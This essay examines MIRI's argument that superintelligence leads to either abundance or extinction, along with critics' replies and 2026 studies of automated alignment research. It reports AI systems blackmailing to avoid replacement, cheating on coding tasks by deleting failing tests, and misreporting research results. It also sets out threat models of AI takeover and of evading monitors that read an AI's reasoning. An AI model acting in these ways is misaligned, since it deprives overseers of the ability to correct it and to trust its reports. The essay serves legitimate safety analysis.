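Suppose a company wants an AI that makes patients healthy. If it rewards the AI whenever patients report no symptoms, it has chosen the wrong goal, because the AI could succeed by persuading patients to keep quiet. This is a failure of outer alignment, like the wish in "The Monkey's Paw". If the company chooses the right goal and rewards real recovery, but the AI ends up pursuing doctors' approval because approval and recovery went together during training, inner alignment has failed.

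MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem because of how developers make modern AI. They write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network until its behavior scores well, rather than writing a goal into the system directly. The procedure measures only what the AI does, so two AIs with different goals could get the same score. MIRI compares this with training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns that certain actions have bad consequences, but it does not come to share your wish to stay alive.

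MIRI also compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped people pass on their genes, but people ended up wanting other things, such as sugar and fat, which once indicated good food. They later used their intelligence to invent junk food. People who learn that sex evolved for reproduction do not usually give up contraception. MIRI infers that a very intelligent AI could pursue some proxy for what its developers rewarded, even when the proxy no longer leads to what they rewarded.

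Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution can change only genes, which contain far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, directly adjusts all the connections in the network. They think this is more like human learning. For example, a child raised where everyone believes that lending money at interest is immoral will very likely believe it too.

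Their comparison is better in one way, since training acts on the network itself. But evolution has equipped a child's brain to pick up the values of the people around her, and nobody knows to what extent neural networks have anything equivalent. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, Mechanize, and wrote their essay in reply to people who say its work will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues were responding mainly to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Its online appendix gives examples of what Yudkowsky and Soares call alien drives: Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all recognizably human. This is a fair reply to the word "alien", but it gives little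 reassurance about the two-outcome claim. The developers presumably did not want these behaviors, and an enormously powerful AI with an ordinary human desire for control could be very dangerous.

### From a wrong goal to human extinction

An AI with the wrong goal is not yet a disaster. MIRI needs several further steps to reach the conclusion that everyone dies.

The argument first assumes that the AI keeps pursuing its goal when something gets in the way. MIRI uses "goal" in a sense that doesn't require feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has a goal because it always plays to win and finds a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one. An AI needs similar persistence to complete long projects, because they run into surprises. But it might persist only until the task is done. An AI that spent a year designing a bridge might have no goal for what happens after the bridge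 opens.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for very different goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both benefit from more computers and electricity. Both would also achieve less of their original goal if somebody switched them off or gave them a different one. Either could therefore treat a person trying to switch it off as an obstacle, even without an instinct for survival.

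This thesis is about what would be useful to an AI, which may still be too risky to attempt. A weak AI that tried to seize a data center would probably fail, and its developers would retrain it, so it might do better by cooperating. MIRI therefore expects a clever AI with the wrong goal to behave well until it is strong enough to win. If so, its good behavior would be poor evidence of its goal.

MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would be strong enough to defeat humanity. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. In one week, they would do about 190 years' worth of thinking at human speed. MIRI says their better technology would let them defeat everyone else, as a modern army would defeat a medieval one. It admits that experiments would slow them down, because physical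 tests would not speed up as much as their thinking. It expects them to plan every test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes because these can work and multiply quickly.

The size of this advantage would depend on how much physical bottlenecks slow research, which is disputed. If experiments set the pace, a superintelligence might need years to build its lead, and people might notice. But the long safety trials that slow a cure for aging need not slow a weapon, because an AI that did not care about people would have no reason to wait for the results.

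In the last step, the AI uses up the air, water, food and sunlight that people need, because the same matter and energy could serve almost any other goal. The AI might also want to prevent people from building a rival superintelligence. MIRI thinks that even if the AI saw no threat in people, its factories could multiply so quickly that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. Each case requires the AI to care too little about people to leave them enough to live on, but doesn't require it to hate them.

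Only some of the steps require a superintelligence.

| Step | What kind of AI it requires |
|---|---|
| Training instills a goal that nobody intended | any trained AI |
| The AI pursues the goal persistently | one that can carry out long projects |
| It seeks resources and avoids shutdown | one that understands its situation well enough to plan |
| It gains a decisive advantage over humanity | a superintelligence, or possibly many capable AIs against weak defenses |
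| It uses up or destroys what people need | one that has already gained that advantage |

An AI in the third row could commit serious crimes, but people could recover from them. With a decisive advantage, it could end humanity. A test in which an AI resorts to blackmail to avoid replacement is therefore evidence for the third step, but almost no evidence for the fourth. Conversely, finding that today's AIs are too weak to overpower anyone doesn't show that their goals are good.

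MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act aggressively. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all five held would be 33 percent. Reaching 90 percent requires about 98 percent for each step. MIRI would object to treating each step as a likely point of failure, because it believes that many routes lead to the same outcome. This is reasonable for the fourth step, since an AI could prepare several ways of taking power and needs only one to work. It is less persuasive for the first step, which depends on what training does.

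### Randomly chosen plans

Rob Bensinger, who wrote most of MIRI's essay, has a version of the argument that does not depend on an AI's goals. He considers a plan picked at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with longer plans given less weight. The only thing known about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

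The argument depends on counting only the plans that succeed. Suppose a random process produces a million plans that contain only research, and one of them succeeds. It also produces a thousand plans that begin by taking control of the world's computers and stopping anyone who might interfere, and a hundred of these succeed because they can handle more obstacles. Plans that seize control are rare among those produced but make up 100 of the 101 that succeed. They are dangerous because control helps with almost any difficult project, not because they contain malice.

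Developers do not pick plans at random, so Bensinger's argument also depends on a claim about current methods. He thinks they are on course to produce AIs whose plans resemble random successful plans more than they resemble the plans of very clever people. He thinks training an AI to imitate people would not necessarily help, because a system can predict people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud.

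The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which has much less support. A language model has learned from many human plans, and its answer to a question about how to build a laboratory usually includes money, permits and staff. Bensinger could reply that human plans do not extend to simulating a brain, so an AI would have to go beyond them. That is possible, but a plan can go beyond what people have done without abandoning all the limits they observe.

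### Knowing what people mean and caring about it

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay to correct a common misreading. He said his point was that human values contain a great deal of information, all of which developers would somehow have to get a superintelligence to care about. He said he had never argued that it would be unable to understand those values. Many readers thought he had, and considered him refuted because a modern language model can easily explain that the person outside the burning building wants his mother alive.

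Bensinger gave the same answer in the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a superintelligence would understand the instruction "be friendly" better than its programmers do, but it would still act on the goal they had actually given it, just as a swindler can understand what his victim wants without caring about it. The programmers could not solve this by asking the finished superintelligence how to build it, since they would need the answer before they started.

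The distinction between knowing and caring is sound, but a more careful form of the objection accepts it. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points to a problem between the two that MIRI called value identification, which is the problem of producing something that developers can consult and that can reliably tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI might understand human values and still not solve this problem, because it could lie or say nothing. Barnett argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 partly solves the problem. Anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and its answers are nearly as sensible as an average person's. It also generally does what users mean, not just what they literally say.

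Barnett quotes several statements that suggest MIRI expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room as a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" and said he ought to remember it as a tagline. Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to become so good with language so early. The quotations support Barnett's history fairly well. The older case for the two-outcome claim rested partly on the argument that nobody could get a usable account of human values into a machine in time, and that argument is now weaker.

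How much this helps depends on what happens when a powerful AI searches for whatever a language model would rate most highly. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that another AI rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope use the example to show that even a very thorough search need not lead an AI to scheme against people, but it also shows that a thorough search finds the rating AI's mistakes. If one plan in a million is disastrous but gets a top rating, a search through a billion plans will turn up about a thousand of them.

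Good behavior is also some evidence of caring, though people disagree about how strong it is. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is very weak evidence because developers trained it to sound friendly, and many different goals could lead an AI to act that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

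People know a lot about coworkers, however, including that they have human brains and that hardly any of them poison their colleagues. A job interview may be a better comparison. A candidate's politeness is some evidence of good character, but rude candidates also know to be polite. An AI's good behavior is stronger evidence when the situation is unlike those in its training. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people put AIs in such situations every day, and that people rarely, if ever, catch these AIs plotting to kill everyone. But hardly any of those AIs could have expected such a plot to work, so their restraint is weak evidence about an AI that could succeed.

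### Counting possible goals

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, argues that only a count of possible minds could justify such a strong claim. The counting argument is that there are immensely many possible goals and very few of them are good for people, so an AI that got its goal more or less at random would almost certainly get a bad one.

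Gyges compares this with the creationist argument that a working protein could not arise because nearly all possible sequences are useless. Evolution could make new proteins by modifying existing ones instead of finding each by chance. For example, the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96 percent similar, so one could be a modified version of the other. AI developers also start from what already exists, mainly human writing and earlier AI systems. Gyges accepts that an AI could acquire hostile goals, and that one trained without information about human values would probably learn few of them, but objects to treating such a result as almost certain.

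Counting the possible ways to fit the training data can give a badly wrong prediction of what a neural network will learn, as an experiment on addition shows. Researchers trained networks on 992 of the hundred million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. A network could get all 992 right and give any answer to the others. Belrose and Pope calculate that the number of ways to do this has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them fail at addition. The trained networks still learned to add numbers they had not seen.

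Networks can learn the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Training passes by many bad solutions without settling on them, so their number alone is weak evidence of where it will end up.

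There is also no single correct way to count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. A "random line" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to draw it, and the same is true of a "random goal".

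In the discussion that follows the essay, its author notes that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse may give it legs. But evolution readily produces clever animals with legs, because legs are useful. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up training so that it similarly favors sparing people. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers really train AI.

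Steven Byrnes, replying to Belrose and Pope, defends a version of the counting argument that gives simple solutions more weight, because training favors them. A rule for addition is much simpler than a table of a hundred million arbitrary answers, so this version correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It offers less reassurance about an AI's goals, because helping people in the way they would want is not an especially simple goal. Byrnes adds that an AI able to deceive its developers would give the right answers to get through training, whatever its goal was. Test problems that would quickly expose a network's inability to add might therefore fail to expose an AI's hidden goal.

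This reply assumes an AI that already has a goal and can plan around its own training. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one. They think an AI learns many habits suited to different situations. People may find it convenient to describe these habits as a goal, but Belrose and Pope think the AI has no separate place where training could put the wrong one. They estimate the chance that AIs will start scheming of their own accord at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. That seems too confident, because showing that a count of goals proves nothing removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a strong reason to rule it out.

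The counting objection applies to the first step of MIRI's argument, in which training instills a goal that nobody intended, and to Bensinger's claim that AI plans would resemble random ones. It does not affect the later steps, because if an AI had the wrong goal and enough power, resources would be useful to it however it got that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that a misaligned superintelligence would be deadly, but they need more than the large number of possible goals to show that misalignment is nearly certain.

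A simple video game provides some evidence for each side. Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead, a goal the researchers did not intend. Putting the coin in random places in about 2 percent of the training games fixed the problem. The researchers could do this because they knew what to vary and a mistake would do no harm. Developers cannot safely include a real chance to overpower humanity in an AI's training. At the first critical try, when a failure could not be undone, they would be relying on what the AI had learned in lower-stakes situations.

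## Whether an imperfectly aligned AI can still be useful

AI systems whose aims are slightly wrong already do valuable work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes how the company's model Claude ran experiments on its own and found ways to make other AI systems safer. The company also disclosed that Claude sometimes cheats at research, for example by reporting only its best results.

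The two-outcome claim is about superintelligence, so a useful but unreliable AI research assistant does not refute it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a period in which AI causes fewer accidents as it gets smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then an AI strong enough to defeat humans stops cooperating, which he called the "treacherous turn". On this view, imperfectly aligned AI can be useful for a while, but that period ends abruptly. Critics think it could last much longer, and that people could use the AIs of that period to make stronger ones safe.

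### Designs that need less alignment

Bostrom divided advanced AI into four types. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. The term covers both genies that are safe to make wishes to and genies that are not, a distinction Yudkowsky drew in describing three kinds of genie. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. A tool is software without goals of its own, such as a route planner.

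| Design | What its users give up | Why it might need less alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | People have to carry out its answers | They can check an answer before acting on it |
| Genie | Work stops until somebody gives the next order | Its aims have to be right for only one job at a time |
| Sovereign | Nothing, if its aims are right | It needs the most |
| Tool | People have to plan the project themselves | Without goals, it has no reason to resist them |

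An oracle is safe only if people can judge its answers. A chemist can test a molecule that an oracle recommends, but nobody could check every consequence of a ten-thousand-page plan for the world economy. A tool's lack of goals may not help much either. The Outcome Pump had no goals, and a tool that searches for plans could return one as bad as the pump's explosion, although somebody would have a chance to read the plan before it was carried out.

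Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page from an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, develops the idea of a genie further. People give a task-directed AGI a series of orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. "Cure this patient's infection" is such an order, but "Make people as healthy as possible" is not, because there is always more to do.

A design like this might need less alignment because the AI can ask its users about anything unclear, before it starts or partway through. Its developers can also make it only as capable as the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing one safe task also takes less knowledge of human values than describing a good future. Someone who wants a cure for cancer has to convey that the treatment must not kill the patients, but doesn't have to decide how society should be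 run. Even so, Arbital suggests only that these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Giving a task an end point doesn't guarantee that an AI will stop there. Suppose you ask for one pink car, and after painting it the AI is 99 percent sure that it is pink. If the AI is built to maximize its chance of success, it can raise that figure by adding another coat, installing cameras and keeping away anyone who owns a different color of paint. Telling it that 95 percent is enough doesn't rule out these extravagant plans, because they also pass 95 percent. Arbital lists "mild optimization", or building an AI that doesn't try that hard, as an open problem, along with limiting side effects. A naive limit on side effects could lead an AI to take control of everything around it so that nothing changes.

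Task-directed AGI also gives its users a continuing temptation to misuse it. The people who build a sovereign can misuse it mainly during development, before it is powerful. The people who command a genie could misuse it at any time, and a genie perfectly aligned with them would help. A limited design can therefore lower the risk of misalignment while raising the risk that its owners will misuse it.

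### Whether asking people makes a genie safer

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in the discussion under the Arbital page that making an AI wait for human orders, as a "genie" does, is a heavy burden and adds little safety. He proposed a "pseudo-genie" that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would say. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day and asks about a randomly chosen 1 percent of them, a person answers 100 questions a day instead of 10,000.

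Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie could cause a catastrophe only if it predicted badly or if the original genie would have caused one too. He did not expect prediction errors to be catastrophic, because an AI would not need a complete account of human values to know that its user is unlikely to order his own death. Most errors would lead it to do something the user didn't quite want, which is regrettable in the same way as other mistakes at work.

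Yudkowsky replied that accurate predictions could still be lethal. An AI that searches for plans its user would approve might find one that would kill him, and correctly predict that he would approve it by mistake. Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard against a system that searches for plans people will approve. But the example does little to show that asking the user is safer than predicting his answer, because a genie that asked him directly would get the same mistaken approval.

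Yudkowsky put more weight on limiting side effects, which he thought an AI could learn to do without predicting everything its user would call harmful. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build safely than a cautious genie. But he acknowledged that getting an AI to do anything you specify might be almost all of the difficulty, in which case a genie would be nearly as hard to build safely.

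That second possibility is close to what MIRI argued in 2025. If developers can't give an AI a goal they chose, they can't give it a limited goal either, so these designs help mainly with outer alignment. Some restrictions don't depend on the AI's goals. A company can keep the AI off the internet or delete it after each task. But these restrictions make the AI less useful, and they have to withstand any workaround it can find.

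### The first critical try

According to MIRI, many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence do not appear in AIs that are "passively safe", meaning too weak to do great harm even if they tried. Developers would therefore have to solve those problems on the first critical try, without practicing on weaker systems. In a comment on the essay, Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research objected that MIRI was assuming AI will become superhuman very quickly. If progress is gradual, he argued, people will have had years of experience with AIs that are nearly as strong.

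Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to a city raising a baby dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Its keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but at some point they have to rely on those lessons with a dragon that can kill them. It makes no difference whether the dragon grows up in a day or in ten years. Raising a hundred dragons with a hundred owners doesn't help either, because the keepers still have to go from groups of dragons that cannot destroy the city to groups that can.

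Shlegeris agreed that no plan could remove all the risk from that step. But he thought Yudkowsky was making a much stronger claim, that the lessons from the safe period would probably fail. A change of conditions isn't enough to show this, because a machine built in America usually works in Australia. An American electric kettle might not, because Australian sockets supply nearly twice the voltage, but someone who knows the voltages can predict this. Similarly, anyone who expects a safeguard to fail should be able to identify the difference that would cause the failure.

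Christiano had already accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepted, and that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, which he rejected. Apollo 11's crew, for example, had to land on the Moon at the first attempt, but two months earlier Apollo 10's crew had rehearsed everything except roughly the last 15 kilometers of the descent.

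A test is less informative if the AI can tell that it is a test. Another commenter compared a superintelligence to a satellite with two sets of software, one for tests and one for launch, whose engineers may try out only the first. Researchers could try to stage a fake chance to take power, but the commenter doubted that they could fool a superintelligence. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, treats this as the fundamental problem and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". The description fits because the AI has to turn down the second and third chances to take over as well as the first.

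Shlegeris accepted that an AI working against its developers would be very hard to test. He responded by comparing when AIs would start trying to take power with when they would become able to succeed. If they start while they are still much weaker than people, researchers have a good chance of catching them and can find out which remedies work. If AIs become better than people at everything before any start plotting, researchers can get help from very capable AIs that are not working against them. The worst case is if both happen at about the same time. He saw no strong reason to expect this, although faster progress would bring the two closer together.

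Yudkowsky thought too much would change for this to work. He imagined two dozen differences between the period when people can survive a failure and the period when they can't. In his example, careful researchers notice early signs of twelve, then think of six more and create them in the laboratory. Nobody foresees the other six. When those arrive, two-thirds of the researchers' solutions still work and one-third fail, and he concluded that everyone would die as a result. He also doubted that any real company would be so careful.

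The numbers are invented, and whether they imply disaster depends on how many of the safeguards have to work. Suppose each of six safeguards has a two-thirds chance of surviving the unforeseen changes. If all six have to work, the chance of safety is (2/3)^6, or 9 percent. If any one is enough, because each can detect a plot and lead somebody to switch the AI off, the chance is 1 − (1/3)^6, or 99.9 percent. One commenter defended roughly the second case.

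Both calculations assume that the safeguards fail independently, which is unlikely if an AI is trying to defeat them. Six monitors that read the AI's written reasoning would all fail if it stopped writing down its plans. So the second figure is much too optimistic unless the safeguards work in very different ways. But Shlegeris also questioned why two dozen things should change at once, since progress in machine learning does not usually involve so many sudden jumps.

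Yudkowsky pointed out that AI coding assistants were already deleting tests that their code failed instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had halted development to wait for a fix. Shlegeris answered that if researchers found remedies that worked well, and AI then improved slowly until it could replace AI researchers, careful researchers could probably expect the remedies to still work after another tenfold increase in effective computing power. But he expected companies to be far more reckless. The two therefore disagree mainly about what a careful developer could achieve, and less about how careful real developers will be.

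### A few years with roughly human-level AI

How long AI stays near the human level matters because such AIs might help make stronger ones safer. The defender of MIRI's essay who had conceded that it exaggerated the speed of AI progress asked whether three years with near-human AI would change its conclusion. Shlegeris thought those years would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, because people could study these AIs, have them do alignment research, and use them to guard stronger systems. He still put the overall chance of takeover at about 35 percent.

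Another commenter put about 60 percent on AIs not scheming until some time after they had overtaken the best human experts at nearly everything. He gave about a 35 percent chance that this would happen and that people would then successfully hand alignment research over to AIs, and he described both figures as guesses. Together they imply a little under a 60 percent chance that the handover would succeed if the AIs were not scheming.

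People on MIRI's side saw no reason why AI would speed up safety research more than research on stronger AI. If it made both ten times as fast, stronger AI would arrive in a tenth of the time, and researchers would have done no more alignment work by then. To benefit from the period before stronger AI arrives, a company would have to put more of its AIs to work on alignment or delay its next model. Competition makes both harder. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, summarizes Yudkowsky as expecting five more groups to be able to build an unsafe AGI within two years of the first, and as thinking that weak systems would not be powerful enough to prevent this.

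Defenders of the middle ground often imagine a chain in which each AI helps align a slightly stronger one. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people can understand a fairly weak AI researcher, which can understand a stronger successor that people can't. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of preserving good aims, and an AI with bad aims always passed them on, ten handovers would preserve good aims only 60 percent of the time. But an AI that wanted to be aligned might notice and repair flaws in its successor, making the chain more reliable as it went on. The outcome depends largely on whether the first AI is good enough at alignment research and is really trying to do it.

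Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* recommends starting with experimental work, whose results are easier to check. Automated researchers could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI, including methods for detecting scheming. Those methods would then help people trust automated research that is harder to check. The plan is complicated by the possibility that the automated researchers are themselves scheming.

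### AI systems that reduced alignment failures

Several 2026 studies tested the experimental part of this plan. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an AI agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents outperformed human researchers at working out how to train a strong AI using only a weaker one's supervision. The largest of these experiments was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which came out in August.

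Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to fix ten kinds of failure in small AI models, one at a time. Four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Then five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. An AI monitor read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used test questions or copied the behavior of a stronger model.

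The score was the share of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect one that the method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that avoided deception 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. The study used three to five tests for each failure and combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

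| Failure | What the model did wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answered confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Hallucination | made claims that its source did not support | 40% |
| Power seeking | took harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | revealed or used personal information improperly | 57% |
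| Social bias | let a person's demographic group influence what it wrote | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | complied with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Prompt injection | obeyed instructions hidden in material it was processing | 79% |
| Deception | stated something it had represented as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | exploited a measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |

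These gains extended beyond the tests the automated researchers were trying to improve scores on. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the researchers had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in almost every comparison using Petri, an audit in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behavior in another.

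The safer models became somewhat worse at following instructions. Their test scores for this fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because each drop was within the margin of error, but their check would usually miss any drop smaller than about 11 points. One such drop could be chance, but drops in all ten cases suggest a real decline, even though some of the models and all of the questions were the same.

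For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated researchers' best method was selected from about 150. Giving the automated researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results. These findings are weaker evidence for the obsolescence claim than they seem, because the automated researchers mostly refined techniques that people had published. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique.

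Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a link in the chain, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They used an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The early version had also already received some training on examples relevant to alignment.

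The automated researchers were themselves imperfectly aligned. A second monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in a few cases a researcher tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from an attempt flagged for cheating. So the researchers were useful even though they could not be fully trusted, as defenders of the middle ground would predict. This was possible because their work was easy to score and they were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

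### Why success on today's models may not carry over

Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a test, and that a minor fault in a weak model could become dangerous in a stronger one. Other failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Observing these would take many long experiments instead of half an hour on one chip, so alignment could improve more slowly than ability. The study also did not check whether the repairs would survive further training on other tasks.

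*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which the British government's AI Security Institute presents on its website, explains why automated research could mislead people even if no AI means to deceive them. If developers train an AI to do research that reviewers accept, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Those mistakes may be unlike any a human researcher would make, and some of the AI's arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate. AIs with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes.

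The last point applies to the August study, in which Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed the suspected cheating. Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20 percent of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but could miss it one time in five if they are copies with the same blind spot.

Chen and colleagues reply that in their experiment a test, rather than a fallible human judge, decided whether a repair worked. This answers the objection well for hallucination, where someone can compare a model's output with its source, but poorly for the failure that matters most to the two-outcome claim, an AI overpowering humanity, because no test can give an AI a real chance to do that. Progress on measurable failures could make things worse if it persuaded a company that its next model was safe. But researchers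 may need experience with ordinary deception before they can learn to detect deception that is deliberate and well hidden.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. The company acknowledges that future models might not. If a stronger automated researcher cheated without writing about it, the monitor could flag fewer violations even as the research became less trustworthy.

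## Outcomes other than safe abundance or extinction

Step 4 of the argument is that an aligned superintelligence would bring vast gains and a misaligned one would kill people. Either half could be wrong. An aligned AI might do enormous harm if somebody tells it to, and a misaligned AI might take over the world but leave people alive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other permanent disasters. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may be healthy and rich. Each disaster needs its own argument. For example, showing that AI could cause an unprecedented global catastrophe is not enough to show that it would cause extinction, because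 people live in so many places and conditions that the catastrophe might not kill all of them.

| Outcome | Is the AI aligned with anyone? | Do people survive? | Who shapes the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe abundance | yes | yes | people in general |
| AI-backed dictatorship | yes, with a few people | probably most of them | the few |
| Mass death from a new weapon | yes, with whoever used it | some or none | the survivors, if any |
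| Gradual disempowerment | possibly every AI is | perhaps | competition that nobody controls |
| Misaligned AI that spares people | no | yes | the AI |
| Misaligned AI that kills everyone | no | no | the AI |

The two-outcome claim recognizes only the top and bottom rows.

### An AI that obeys a few people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could remove this check by replacing these people with machines that obey the ruler.

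Suppose a president needs fifty commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If AI that always obeys the president commands all fifty units, none refuses. Real officers watch what the others do, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so 0.5 percent is too low an estimate of its chance of success. But the example shows that perfect obedience can be dangerous, even though it sounds like a safety feature, because it removes the possibility that commanders will refuse an illegal order.

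The plotters would not need to hold office already. People at a company that builds military AI could hide instructions in it, so that it served the government only until they ordered otherwise. Once robots can build more robots, a leading company might even build its own army. A regime that took power this way could also last much longer than earlier dictatorships, because human supporters change their minds and die, while a ruler could copy an AI's values unchanged for centuries.

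Developers could train AI to refuse to help with coups, which would probably prevent some of them. But an AI that refuses its commander's orders is aligned with a law or principle instead of its user, and somebody still has to choose it. A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI with weapons while getting rid of the people who might have kept it in check, which would give an AI with hidden aims a good opportunity to seize power.

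### Dangerous knowledge in many hands

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or machines wield it. He thinks the usual question, whether a superintelligence would escape human control, gets too much attention. In his example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus that would kill most of humanity, and an AI that simply does what its user intends would help.

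Developers already train their systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. Nearly everyone wants AI that understands the world as well as possible, and developers can all measure that understanding against the same reality. People disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share, so armies, companies and open-source groups will set different limits. Removing the refusals can also be cheap. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model, which then gave much more help with pandemic agents.

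Nielsen (2026) gives another example in *Which Future?*. The Arc Institute trained a biological model, Evo 2, on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants, so the model is very bad at generating human viruses. But the institute released the model and its training code, and its researchers acknowledged that further training might undo the precaution. Companies that develop gene therapies have a good reason to do that training, because they use modified human viruses to deliver genes.

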